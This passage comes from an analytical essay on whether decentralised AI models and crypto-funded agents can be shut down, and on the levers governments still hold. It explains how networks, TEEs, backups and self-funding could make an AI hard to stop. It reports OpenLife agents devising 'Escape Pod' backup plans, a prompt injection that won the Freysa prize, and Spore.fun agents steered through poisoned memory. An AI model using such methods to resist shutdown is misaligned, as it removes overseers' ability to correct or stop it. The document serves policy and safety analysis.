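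Long says that all participants would have to withdraw their computers within a short time. That is too pessimistic for a model in pieces, because the loss of one piece stops all the others. Suppose 100 machines take part and the authorities remove each one independently with probability 80%. If every machine holds the whole model, the chance that no copy survives is 0.8^100, or about one in five billion. If the network divides the model into ten pieces and keeps each on ten machines, the chance of losing every copy of a particular piece is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The chance of losing at least one of the ten pieces is

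1 − (1 − 0.8^10)^10 ≈ 68%

Authorities who knew which ten machines held a particular piece of the model could stop it by removing only those machines. The network can make this harder by hiding which machines hold which pieces and by copying a piece to new machines when it is at risk of being lost, so the authorities would have to act quickly. Backups elsewhere would also help preserve the model, but anyone who held backups of all the pieces would have a complete model to run, steal or surrender to a court.

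### Whether decentralisation lowers the risk overall

Long argues that, despite the No-Off Problem, decentralised development would be safer on balance than leaving the strongest models to a few companies. If schools everywhere used AI tutors built on a handful of models, those models' owners would shape what students believed. Shared ownership would spread that influence and give small countries a say in models they could not afford to build. Long also thinks it would weaken the race between companies, because cooperating would produce better models than competing. Since everyone could inspect the training data and methods, nobody could secretly plant harmful behaviour in a model.

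The point about concentrated power is the strongest of these. Kryś and colleagues also list it as a benefit, though they take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall. The argument about the race depends on networks gathering more computing power than the largest companies, which looks unlikely this decade. Until then, the networks add competitors to the race. Long's design also pays contributors for building the most useful model at the lowest cost, so they have much the same reason as companies to neglect safety.

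Publishing the training recipe helps outsiders look for faults, but Long goes too far in saying that it removes all hidden dangers. A model can still learn unintended bad behaviour from published data. If strangers contribute to training, some may also try to plant bad behaviour, which is why Covenant-72B needed a validator.

Long also expects collective decisions to prevent misuse, since no individual could change the model alone. That depends on who controls the votes, and an attacker may be able to buy them, as happened on Neutron. Participants who profit from a dangerous model could also vote to keep it running. Long argues that overall risk would be lower by weighing several likely, moderate benefits against a less likely but possibly irreversible danger, but he estimates neither. His argument is a weak reason to give up the ability to stop AI, though it reasonably supports spreading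 its ownership.

Kryś and colleagues see the same danger but are more cautious about how soon it will arrive. They point out that anyone can download a published model, but running it for many users still takes specialised chips. These are expensive and mostly sit in large data centres, where governments can find them. A true peer-to-peer network could remove that point of intervention. But in 2025 no training system had become fully decentralised, and they expected companies with large data centres to stay ahead, partly because those companies can also adopt any improvement in decentralised methods. They consider controls on chips still relevant because methods that need less communication don't necessarily reduce the number of chips required.

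Their more immediate worry is "compute structuring". Some rules apply only to training runs above a certain amount of computing, so a developer could avoid them by splitting a large run into smaller jobs at different cloud companies. None of the companies would notice that its job was part of a larger run. Methods like DiLoCo make this easier because the jobs rarely need to exchange data. INTELLECT-1's machines did so only once every 38 minutes. Governments could face this problem even if nobody built a network without an operator.

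### Published weights and models tied to a network

A model can outlast its developer without depending on any network. Covenant AI published Covenant-72B's weights under a licence that lets anyone use them. At 2 bytes per weight, they take up 144 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Downloaded copies remain even if the service that distributed them shuts down, as songs did on Napster users' computers. People can use the model without Bittensor or any other blockchain, so stopping the training network now would not affect it.

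Long, by contrast, proposes models whose weights would exist only in pieces across the network, so that nobody could copy the full set. Contributors would receive credentials in proportion to the computing they supplied, and only people with credentials could use the model. Anyone with a full copy of the weights could run the model more cheaply in a data centre, which would make the credentials worthless.

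A thief might still collect every stage of the model by repeatedly leaving the network and rejoining under new names. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by regularly changing all the stages so that those taken at different times don't work together. Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 3 and the next multiplies by 2, so together they multiply by 6. The network multiplies the first stage by 5 and divides the second by 5, which makes them 15 and 0.4 but keeps the total at 6. Later it does the same with 4, giving 60 and 0.1. A thief who took the first stage between the two changes and the second stage after both has 15 and 0.1, which together multiply by 1.5 instead of 6.

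The real system does this with large tables of random numbers, called matrices, and discards each one after use. In tests on two models with about half a billion and one billion weights, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on the models' predictions. A change every 30 seconds slowed the models' answers by about 3%.

Long and colleagues found that a thief who stitched together mismatched pieces could repair the model with further training, but would need at least 60% as much text as training from scratch. That would deter most thieves, but it falls short of the standard Long set in 2024, that extracting a usable model should take more computing than training a new one. The protection also depends on no attacker controlling more than a small share of the machines, and for a given share, the risk rises steeply with the number of copies of each piece. A network that keeps many copies to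 survive raids may therefore be easier to steal from.

| | Published weights | Long's proposed models |
|---|---|---|
| Who can run the model | Anyone with a copy and enough chips | The network's participants, acting together |
| Who can change it | Anyone with a copy | Whoever controls the network's decisions |
| What would end it | Removing every copy | Losing every copy of one piece, or too few willing participants |
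| What removing its safeguards takes | Further training by one person | The network's consent, or theft of the weights |

Published weights are much harder to destroy than a model tied to a network, but a person who runs them at scale needs a data centre with an owner, and authorities can shut down each running copy separately. The network's model might disappear for good if its participants left. While it is profitable, however, it has no single owner whom authorities can order to shut it down. Long is right that his design offers better protection against people who retrain a model for harmful purposes, but it would also make a dangerous model harder to switch off, unless one group had kept control of the network.

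### Who controls Bittensor

Bittensor, the blockchain that coordinated Covenant-72B's training, rewards people for contributing to AI projects. Each project has its own section of the network, called a subnet, and Covenant-72B used Subnet 3. In July 2024, after thieves emptied a number of users' wallets, the foundation behind Bittensor protected users by stopping the chain from processing transactions, much as BNB Smart Chain's validators had done in 2022. The foundation could do this because it then ran the validators that produced Bittensor's blocks.

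In April 2026, a month after describing its model, Covenant AI accused one of Bittensor's founders of controlling the network in practice. He rejected the charge. Both sides had money and reputations at stake, and the 2024 halt doesn't show who held power two years later. A better test would be who could halt the chain, change its software or cut off a subnet's rewards without anyone else's agreement.

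If Covenant AI was right, a government that wanted to interrupt training on Bittensor could start by ordering one person to stop the rewards. The order would not affect Covenant-72B, whose weights anyone can download. But it could make the next model harder to train, because people with eight B200 GPUs can earn money elsewhere and would have little reason to stay without the rewards.

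## AI agents with their own keys and rented computers (2024–2026)

GPU owners can also rent out their hardware for cryptocurrency, and the customer can be an AI agent. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do and then does it, for example by posting a message or making a payment. Since 2024, developers have given some agents their own wallets, along with the private keys. An agent that earned enough could in principle keep renting computers after its developer stopped paying for them or wanted it switched off.

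Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has worked on AI safety for about 15 years, thinks it is silly to assume people could switch off an advanced AI. The blogger shanzson, in *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*, quotes his challenge to anyone who disagrees: "Turn off Bitcoin network. Go ahead, I'll wait". Yampolskiy added that an AI, unlike Bitcoin, could be smarter than its opponents, copy itself and act against them first. shanzson extends the comparison to an imagined agent that holds bitcoin and spends it on computing power from decentralised networks. Yampolskiy told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that confining an advanced AI only gains developers time, since it might be able to escape while they are testing it.

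*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes six layers of technology that might make an agent hard to stop, because each makes it harder for any one party to intervene.

| Layer | How it protects the agent |
|---|---|
| Cables and data centres | There are many routes, so one break doesn't disconnect the world |
| Internet protocols | Traffic can go around a blocked connection |
| Blockchain | Nobody can change the agent's contracts or halt them alone |
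| Rental network | Many independent owners offer machines in return for tokens |
| Trusted execution environment (TEE) | The machine's owner can't read or alter the program |
| The agent itself | It has its own model, memory and private keys |

Hu and Rong call the degree to which such systems resist being overridden "infrastructural hardness". It increases with the number of machines involved, and is greater if only the agent holds its keys, if nobody can change its code, and if it can pay its own costs without relying on a single provider. An agent's intelligence doesn't affect its hardness, so a simple program on a large blockchain may be much harder to stop than a brilliant agent on one company's cloud.

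Hu and Rong call an agent "sovereign" if no single party can shut it down. This is a weaker condition than being unstoppable, since an agent that two companies could shut down together would still qualify. Hu and Rong accept that parties acting together might be able to stop a sovereign agent.

An agent also needs all its layers at once, so they don't protect it the way extra copies protect a file, where one surviving copy is enough. Suppose an agent relies on five services, and each independently has a 90% chance of surviving an attempt to cut it off. The agent has a 0.9^5, or 59%, chance of keeping all five. If it has a spare for each service that is equally likely to survive, the chance of losing both a service and its spare is 1%, and the chance of keeping all five services running rises to 0.99^5, or 95%. An agent's survival therefore depends heavily on whether it can replace the services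 it loses.

### What a TEE guarantees

The owner of a computer can normally read and change anything on it. If an agent kept its private keys on an ordinary rented machine, the owner could copy them and take the agent's money. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this by running the program in an area of the processor where the hardware blocks access by the operating system and the owner.

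The processor can also issue a signed statement that includes the hash of the program it is running, a procedure called remote attestation. Anyone with the published code can compute its hash and check that it matches the one in the statement. This lets people who send money to an agent check that its developer hasn't secretly swapped in different code, provided they trust the chip maker, whose keys the signature depends on. Attestation doesn't show that the program is safe, and a TEE protects harmful programs as well as useful ones.

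A TEE does not stop the owner from switching the machine off or disconnecting it from the internet. Hu and Rong point out that an owner can't see what is running inside a TEE, so authorities who want to stop one agent may first have to work out which machine it is on. Once the machine is off, the agent can resume on another only if its keys and memory are backed up, and whoever controls that backup has a good deal of control over the agent.

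Developers can also give up control for a limited time. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent called tee_hee_he, whose passwords for the social network X and keys for an Ethereum wallet were generated inside a TEE. No developer could act as the agent during the experiment, but a timed release let people recover the credentials later.

### Truth Terminal and Freysa

The New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey launched the chatbot Truth Terminal on X in June 2024. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* traces its eccentric style to training on the ramblings of two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave Truth Terminal $50,000 in bitcoin. Fans then launched a token, GOAT, whose total value peaked at about $1 billion in late 2024.

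*Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes Truth Terminal as managing its X account and wallet independently. But according to Telegrafi's *A guy who made millions from cryptocurrencies*, the chatbot reads its feed and writes replies but can't post them without Andy Ayrey. In Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he describes choosing among alternative continuations of its text. According to *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025), he considers it "irresponsible" to make the chatbot completely autonomous, and he prompts it for other responses if it is about to post something like a call to riot. He still tries to pick the response that best represents what the AI intended.

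Ayrey also controlled the money. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that Ayrey sold tokens people had donated to the chatbot, on condition that the buyer held them responsibly. The wallet kept more than $7.4 million worth, according to Vasileva in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*. Ayrey could have stopped the project at any time, and X could have closed the account. By October 2025 he was setting up a non-profit foundation around the chatbot.

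An agent may not need to escape human control if it has a willing helper. Ayrey says Truth Terminal persuaded him to act on its behalf, and a chatbot with such a helper can raise millions without holding any keys. The case is therefore poor evidence that an agent can escape human control.

In Freysa, a game that began in November 2024, players tried to talk a chatbot into releasing a prize fund it had been instructed to protect. The chatbot had power over only that decision. Hu and Rong say that nobody could override its decisions about the money except by persuading it. One player won about $47,000 with a message that convinced the chatbot that its function for paying out money was for receiving it. The fund was on a blockchain, but the language model was far too large to run there, so whoever ran it on ordinary computers could have ended the game by switching the model off.

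### Spore.fun

Spore.fun went further than either, because its agents were supposed to earn enough to cover their own costs and create new agents without human help. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala, a network that rents out machines with TEEs, launched it on December 25, 2024. For *Spore in the Wild* (2025), Hu and Rong followed the experiment until May 2025, collecting 17,214 posts by the original agent, tracing payments on the Solana blockchain, and interviewing two of the developers.

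Each agent ran inside a TEE on Phala's network, which also held its keys. The agent issued its own token on Solana, promoted it on X, and was meant to pay its rent from the proceeds. If the total value of its tokens reached $500,000, it could produce "children", new agents with slightly altered settings. If it didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, it was supposed to shut itself down.

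The original agent produced two child agents, Adam and Eve, followed by six agents in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By May 18, 2025, less than five months after the launch, all thirteen descendants had stopped running. The original agent was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet.

The agents also needed more human help than the rules allowed. Automated traders watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought up the tokens before ordinary buyers could, so the developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to protect later generations. The TEE kept outsiders from changing an agent's program, but people on X found that they could change its behaviour by sending it messages, which it stored and drew on when writing. According to one developer, adversaries sent an agent so many messages about "Betty's token" that it came to treat the token as its own.

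*Sovereign Agents* says that even Spore.fun's developers can't terminate an agent once it is running, but the same researchers' 2025 study says the developers had a kill switch and could end any agent at will. A developer interviewed for *Trustless Autonomy* described an automatic version, in which the server stopped running an agent if the value of its tokens fell for two weeks. The 2025 accounts are more credible on this point because they draw on interviews with the people who built the system.

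### Why people build them

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had deployed such agents and analysed ten public recordings, most of them from an Ethereum conference. They recruited by emailing known developers and asking them to suggest others. Several interviewees worked for companies that rent out decentralised computing, so the study is better evidence of what people in the industry think than of how well the technology works.

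Their main motive was distrust of other people. A developer who controls a token's funds can sell everything and disappear, and one interviewee thought buyers felt safer when an agent held the keys. Another said people wouldn't deposit money with an agent unless they could check that it had no back door. Some also wanted agents to carry out a group's decisions without anyone having to get up at 3 a.m. to sign a payment.

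Many of them also had doubts. One compared giving agents such power to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database". Another said it was hard to prove that an agent had shut down for good and wouldn't start again elsewhere, which would make a shutdown order very hard to enforce. Some favoured letting human "counselors" veto risky actions, or letting a group of keyholders freeze an agent.

A game developer doubted that current agents were hard to stop. An agent whose logic was entirely in smart contracts might be, the developer said, but most agents would "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access". (An API is the connection through which one program uses another company's service.) A third interviewee pointed out that the models weren't on a blockchain and that agents communicated mostly on centralised platforms.

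### Who could still intervene

The Spore.fun agents had more protection than Truth Terminal or Freysa, but they still depended on several outside parties.

| Party | What it could do | What the agent would need to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Refuse requests, if the agent uses a company's service | Another model, such as one with published weights |
| Chip maker | Stop vouching for a type of chip, so that outsiders no longer trust its attestations | Other chips, or users who don't check |
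| Host | Switch off the machine | Another host, and a backup of its keys and memory |
| X | Suspend the account | A new account, or an audience elsewhere |
| Token buyers | Stop buying, or sell | Savings or another source of income |

The chip maker has the least immediate power, because a program already running would continue without a valid attestation. The host can stop the agent at once, but other hosts may take it. X is harder to replace because an agent can't move its followers to another platform. Hu and Rong noted in 2025 that X limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day and requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools. The buyers may matter most, since the agents were supposed to cover their costs with what they earned from tokens.

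Blockchain validators are another possible point of control. *Sovereign Agents* states that validators can't reject particular transactions without breaking the rules and facing penalties. But most of Ethereum's large block builders left out Tornado Cash transactions and faced no such penalties.

Agents' money is also usually easier to freeze than bitcoin. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) finds that most agents use stablecoins, particularly USDC, because they need predictable prices. Circle can freeze USDC, as it did in Tornado Cash's pools. An agent could hold ether or bitcoin instead, but it might be unable to pay its rent if the price fell.

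Hu and Rong are right that responsibility becomes hard to assign when every party can blame another, but they go too far in treating the parties as powerless. A host that can't see what a program is doing can still switch it off once somebody identifies the machine it runs on. One interviewee in the 2025 study thought their team was legally responsible for an agent because the team controlled whether it kept running, even though somebody else had launched its token.

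### Six agents that had to earn a living

In spring 2026, Masumori, Doi and colleagues, researchers in Japan, tested whether agents could support themselves (*OpenLife*, 2026). They ran six agents for about twelve weeks, with internet access and a fixed starting balance of $600 that fell each time the agents used a model. Running out of money would count as death. The researchers removed an instruction in the agents' original software not to pursue self-preservation, and told the agents they were artificial life.

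None of the agents earned enough to keep running, so from May 9 the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent called sami, which was the project's first independent income. Masumori and colleagues found the models much better at solving problems that people gave them than at finding work that would keep them running.

This was difficult partly because websites repeatedly required phone numbers or tests that only a human was supposed to pass, so people had to create accounts for the agents. Five of the six agents also relied on models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which could have refused to serve them. The sixth used a model on a local machine. The researchers could halt any agent and reported no attempts to get around their controls.

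The agents began planning for the loss of their computers. They devised an "Escape Pod" procedure in which the group would confirm that an agent's host had failed before an encrypted copy of the agent could move elsewhere. They also had a system for signing records of one another's memory to verify that a returning agent was genuine. These plans are weak evidence of a drive to survive, because the researchers had told the agents to think of themselves as living things. But the plans show that agents can work out what backups they would need, even if they can't yet pay for them. A trial of six agents over twelve weeks also provides little evidence of what more capable models could earn.

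### How far the Bitcoin comparison holds

Yampolskiy's comparison works well for programs small enough to run on a blockchain. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes one that three of the OpenLife researchers had built earlier. It ran successfully on an Ethereum test network in 2022. On the main network, no single host could remove such a contract. The comparison also works for an agent's tokens, which people could keep trading after the agent stopped.

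Running many copies to resist shutdown works less well for an agent that needs a large language model. Thousands of people run Bitcoin nodes at their own expense, whereas an agent has to pay for each running copy of itself. Suppose a machine that can run a model with 70 billion weights costs $100 a day. If the original Spore.fun agent could spend all of its $114,072, it could run one copy for a little over three years, ten copies for less than four months, or a thousand copies for about a day.

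An agent could save money by running one copy of itself and storing the others cheaply. Each time authorities found the running copy, another could start on a new machine. The agent would be hard to stop while it had money and hosts would accept it. If it also made money for the people running it, they would have a reason to keep it going, and that incentive is the core of Long's No-Off Problem.

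The supply of machines may be smaller than it looks. Wu reports that io.net, a network for renting GPUs, lists 327,000 devices, but that only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. Many of the registrations are old or fake. These networks also rely on subsidies. Chutes, a leading part of Bittensor, pays out 20 to 40 times as much in token rewards as it receives from customers. If people lost interest in the tokens, machine owners would have to charge agents more or find other customers, and agents that fund themselves by selling tokens would have less money to pay them.

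None of this would stop an agent that could get computing power without paying for it. shanzson argues that an AI could escape and copy itself if it were good enough at hacking, even if it were not superintelligent. The GameOver Zeus malware infected at least half a million computers, though few home computers could run a large model today. A stolen data-centre account would be more useful, but the agent could lose it once the owner noticed the bill. Unlike people who run Bitcoin nodes, the agent's victims would also try to remove it. Yampolskiy's warning is therefore most convincing when applied to AI that is much better than today's agents at hacking, earning money or winning people over.

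## What governments can still control (2025–2026)

On June 12, 2026, the US government shut off two of the world's most capable AI models by sending a letter to their developer, Anthropic. Anthropic could comply within hours because it kept the weights on servers it controlled. The letter would have had much less effect if people had already downloaded the models, or if the models had powered agents that could pay for their own computers.

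### The letter to Anthropic

Two days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The government had previously used export controls on AI chips, but not to cut off access to a model.

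The dispute was about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found one serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

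On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos but Major Questions Remain*). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity (The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*).

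The order's legal basis is doubtful. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Rozenshtein thinks model weights fit that law best, but customers never receive them, so a control on weights alone would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees. It is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to cover remote access, which suggests members thought existing law did not. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that the letter targeted the models themselves and identified no particular output as a controlled item.

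Anthropic obeyed at once and the department backed down within three weeks, so the episode shows how fast such an order can work but not whether a court would uphold it.

### The same order in three deployments

A government that wants to stop an AI model might face any of three kinds of deployment. In the first, one company serves the model from its own systems, as Anthropic does. In the second, the developer has published the weights, and customers run them on machines they rent from many hosts. In the third, an agent uses the published weights, pays for its machines, and keeps its money and some of its rules on Ethereum.

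| | Served by one company | Published weights on rented machines | Agent on a permissionless network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer can stop | Every running copy | Its own copies and its own download page | Whatever its remaining keys control |
| Who else can act | The company's data-centre suppliers | Each host, on its own machines | Each host, and the issuers of any stablecoins the agent holds |
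| Speed | Hours | Hours once a host finds the copy | Hours once a host finds it, but the agent may restart elsewhere |
| What survives | The weights, in the company's hands | Every downloaded copy | The contracts, the agent's ether, and any backups |

A real example of the second deployment appeared a day after the order, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download it and run it on their own hardware, as Lawfare reported. If the Commerce Department had sent Z.ai the same letter a week later, and Z.ai had obeyed, customers who already had the weights could have kept using the model. To stop them, the department would have had to approach the hosts, many of them abroad, and each host would have had to work out which customers were running it.

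The order did lock down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although Goertzel, in *The Anthropic Fable Farce*, treats that week as close to a controlled experiment showing that nobody can lock down a centralised model. GLM-5.2 defeated the order's purpose only if it could help with the same cyberattacks, and Z.ai must have been preparing its release long before officials in Washington wrote the letter.

In the third deployment, how hard the agent is to stop depends largely on where it gets its model. An agent that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access on June 12 along with everyone else, even if its money was on a blockchain. An agent that runs on published weights is as hard to stop as any other copy of the model. The blockchain protects the agent's money and contracts directly, but it helps the model only indirectly, by letting the agent pay for a new machine without anyone's permission.

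American policy is strictest about closed models, which are the easiest to stop. After the dispute, the administration completed a framework for testing powerful models before release. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and that submitting them is voluntary. The Center for American Progress calls it voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In mid-October, the administration had still not published the framework, and Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

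The exemption for open models may help American companies compete with free Chinese ones, but it is hard to defend on safety grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model if it finds a flaw after release, but nobody can withdraw published weights, so testing before release matters more for open models.

### Before the weights are public

A government that forbids a developer to publish a dangerous model's weights doesn't have to track down copies. The ban works immediately, but it is useless once somebody has published or stolen the weights. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) describe how people produce altered versions of an open model within days of its release, then build them into systems whose owners have no connection with the original developer.

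The Biden administration briefly put model weights on the American export control list, but the Trump administration removed them. On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its own list of controlled exports, and required companies to register such exports in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that what counts as an export is less clear for a model than for a metal. If posting weights online counted, the Chinese government could decide which Chinese companies' models the rest of the world could download.

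Such controls fail if even one capable developer works in a country without them. In the United States, they may also restrict speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would still build constitutional protections into any licensing system. In American law, those protections usually include clear criteria, a prompt decision and access to a court, none of which the June letter provided.

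### Chips and rented computing power

An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licences to export advanced AI chips to data centres anywhere in the world that may supply computing power to Chinese companies. It adds requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that the Commerce Department's lawyers had concluded in the mid-2000s that the department had no authority over computing power supplied from abroad, and that the department claims this authority in the new rule.

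The rule was meant to close a real gap. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot used advanced American chips without importing them by training its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. Fedasiuk thinks the rule's success will depend on enforcement. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that export controls in general depend on someone being able to check what a buyer does with the chips after the sale, but do not provide a way to do it.

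Export controls take months or years to have an effect, because chips already in data centres keep running. They can limit how many large models a country trains and how many copies it runs for the public, but they do little to stop a single copy of a model already in circulation. The new rule also depends on data centres knowing their customers' nationality, and an AI agent renting a machine with cryptocurrency has no nationality.

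### Customer checks by hosts

Hosting companies can switch off a machine faster than any regulator can, as Hetzner did to the Solana validators it hosted, but it is hard to know which machine to switch off.

Ansari finds that cloud companies already collect much of the information they would need to spot a large training run, such as how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power the chips draw. Software trained on such data has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but only in cooperative conditions. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Customers can also make a run harder to recognise by dividing it among several cloud companies, the "compute structuring" that Kryś and colleagues worry about.

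Checks aimed at training would also miss most agents. A training run on 100,000 chips for 100 days uses 240 million chip-hours. An agent running continuously on eight chips for a year uses about 70,000, less than a three-thousandth as much. To find the agent by its chip use, hosts would have to investigate a vast number of ordinary businesses.

They could instead verify every customer's identity, as banks do. A 2023 executive order called for American cloud companies to do this for foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari considers such checks feasible in the near term, though a customer refused by one host can try another. Networks that match anonymous customers with GPU owners don't make these checks, but a government could hold the owners responsible for making them. Enforcing that against a few large owners would be practical, but a thousand people with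 one machine each would be about as hard to police as file-sharers were. If the agent runs inside a TEE, even a cooperative owner can't see what it is.

### Money

When authorities can't find where an agent is running, they might still stop it by cutting off its funds, because an agent that can't pay for the machine it rents will lose access to it.

Stablecoin issuers are the quickest to act, but as the Binance theft showed, they can't freeze a thief's ether or bitcoin. Suppose an agent has $60,000, half in USDC and half in ether, and pays $100 a day for a machine, so it can run for 600 days. If Circle freezes the USDC, the agent can still run for 300 days at the same ether price, and investigators can use that time to find the machine.

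Governments can also control ether through exchanges, though more slowly. Most GPU owners have to pay for electricity in ordinary money, so they, or whoever buys their tokens, will probably use an exchange eventually. The exchange can refuse coins it traces to a listed address. A GPU owner who expects this has a reason not to host the agent.

This kind of pressure worked on Tornado Cash, but its ordinary users could easily leave, whereas an agent that needs a machine will look for a host willing to serve it despite the pressure. It could also use a mixer or a service like zkAPI to hide. Payment controls don't work if a human supporter can pay for the agent with a credit card. They are most promising against agents that hold stablecoins, as Wu found most do.

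Hu and Rong argue that cutting off an agent's funds stops being effective once the agent earns its own income. This applies if the agent can receive and spend that income without an intermediary, but an agent paid in USDC has an intermediary for every payment, even if it has never had an employer.

### Deployers and agents' identities

Hu and Rong distinguish two ways laws can fail against decentralised AI. In an "accountability gap", authorities can't identify anyone responsible for a system. In an "incapacitation gap", they know who is responsible, but that person can't change or stop it. Hu and Rong give Tornado Cash as an example of the second, because it kept running after Pertsev's conviction.

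Punishment couldn't change the Tornado Cash pools, but legal risk can affect what other people do. It seems to have done so in August 2023, when most large block builders dropped Tornado Cash transactions. The threat of liability is most useful before deployment, when a developer can still decide to keep a key. After deployment it works very slowly, as in the prosecution of Roman Storm, which is in its fourth year.

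The Fifth Circuit's ruling created an incentive to give up control. A legislature could reverse that incentive by making anyone who deploys an agent liable for the harm it does, with heavier penalties if they deliberately left themselves no way to stop it. Such a law would not deter people who are anonymous or outside its jurisdiction, but it would influence companies and investors, who supply much of the money for these projects.

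Identity schemes for agents are meant to address the accountability gap. Under "Know Your Agent", a proposal modelled on the checks banks run on customers, each agent has a lasting identifier, such as its wallet address. A website or host could ask for the identifier, check the agent's signature, and refuse agents with no identifier or a bad record. Revoking an identifier could take effect within minutes at services that check it.

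So far the evidence for this is indirect. Websites that required phone numbers hindered the OpenLife agents until people created accounts for them. Hu and Rong point out that a wallet address may also reveal nothing about the person behind it. A scheme that linked every agent to a named person would be more useful, but its register would have to be secure, and criminals would pay people to lend their names.

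### Stop functions required by law

European Union law already requires a stop function in some smart contracts. Article 36 of the Data Act, which began to apply on September 12, 2025, covers contracts that carry out agreements to share data, for example between a manufacturer and a repair firm. The seller of the application, or whoever deploys such contracts for others as a business, must make sure the contracts can be ended or interrupted. They must also control access and make it possible to archive the data when a contract stops.

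An immutable contract can't comply with the article, but the article doesn't apply to most of Ethereum's programs, including mixers, investment funds like The DAO and token exchanges, unless they carry out data-sharing agreements. In November 2025, two months after the article took effect, the European Commission proposed deleting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital rules. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree. Even a broader rule would not by itself stop an AI agent. Pausing the agent's contract might trap its money, but the model would keep running on a rented computer until the rental payments stopped.

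The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model, cut off users and suspend particular accounts. It would apply to companies that offer a model as a hosted service and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the computing to develop the model cost more than $100 million. Anthropic fits this description and evidently had such a switch in June. The bill leaves out developers who only publish weights, although the Secretary of Homeland Security could widen the definitions each year.

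The company would operate the switch, and the secretary could order the company to use it after an incident, such as unintended conduct that kills ten people or a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction. Disobeying could cost the company $20 million a day. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary refused or didn't respond within five days, the company could go to a federal appeals court. The secretary would also have to report each order to Congress. These safeguards are better than those in June, when the government acted on a disputed risk without publishing its legal basis. But five days offline could still badly damage a company, so an official could use the threat of an order to extract other concessions.

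Article 36 doesn't specify who holds the key, so each business chooses. If one employee holds it, someone who steals the key or bribes that employee may be able to stop the service. A council like Arbitrum's protects against this, though it acts more slowly. A government that wants to abuse the power can still pressure all the members in its territory.

A stop function could also be built into the chips. Ansari describes a design in which thousands of small circuits on a chip each hold an allowance of computation that runs down as the chip works. The chip stops unless it receives a new signed licence. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100. The design would cover published weights and agents as well as hosted models, provided they ran on the new chips. Nobody has a working prototype, and the estimates Ansari cites imply five and a half to eight years of development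 and deployment, during which older chips would remain in use.

Whoever held the licensing key would have great power. The chip can't distinguish a dangerous agent from a hospital's diagnostic system, so the keyholder might have to choose between stopping both and stopping neither. Other countries would have good reason not to buy chips that the US government could switch off.

### Disabling the networks themselves

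If authorities can't find the machines a dangerous AI is using, they might consider disabling computers or networks everywhere. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined this response to an AI that had spread around the world, could survive without people to maintain it, and threatened humanity or the US government's survival. He considered only measures the United States might take alone and at short notice.

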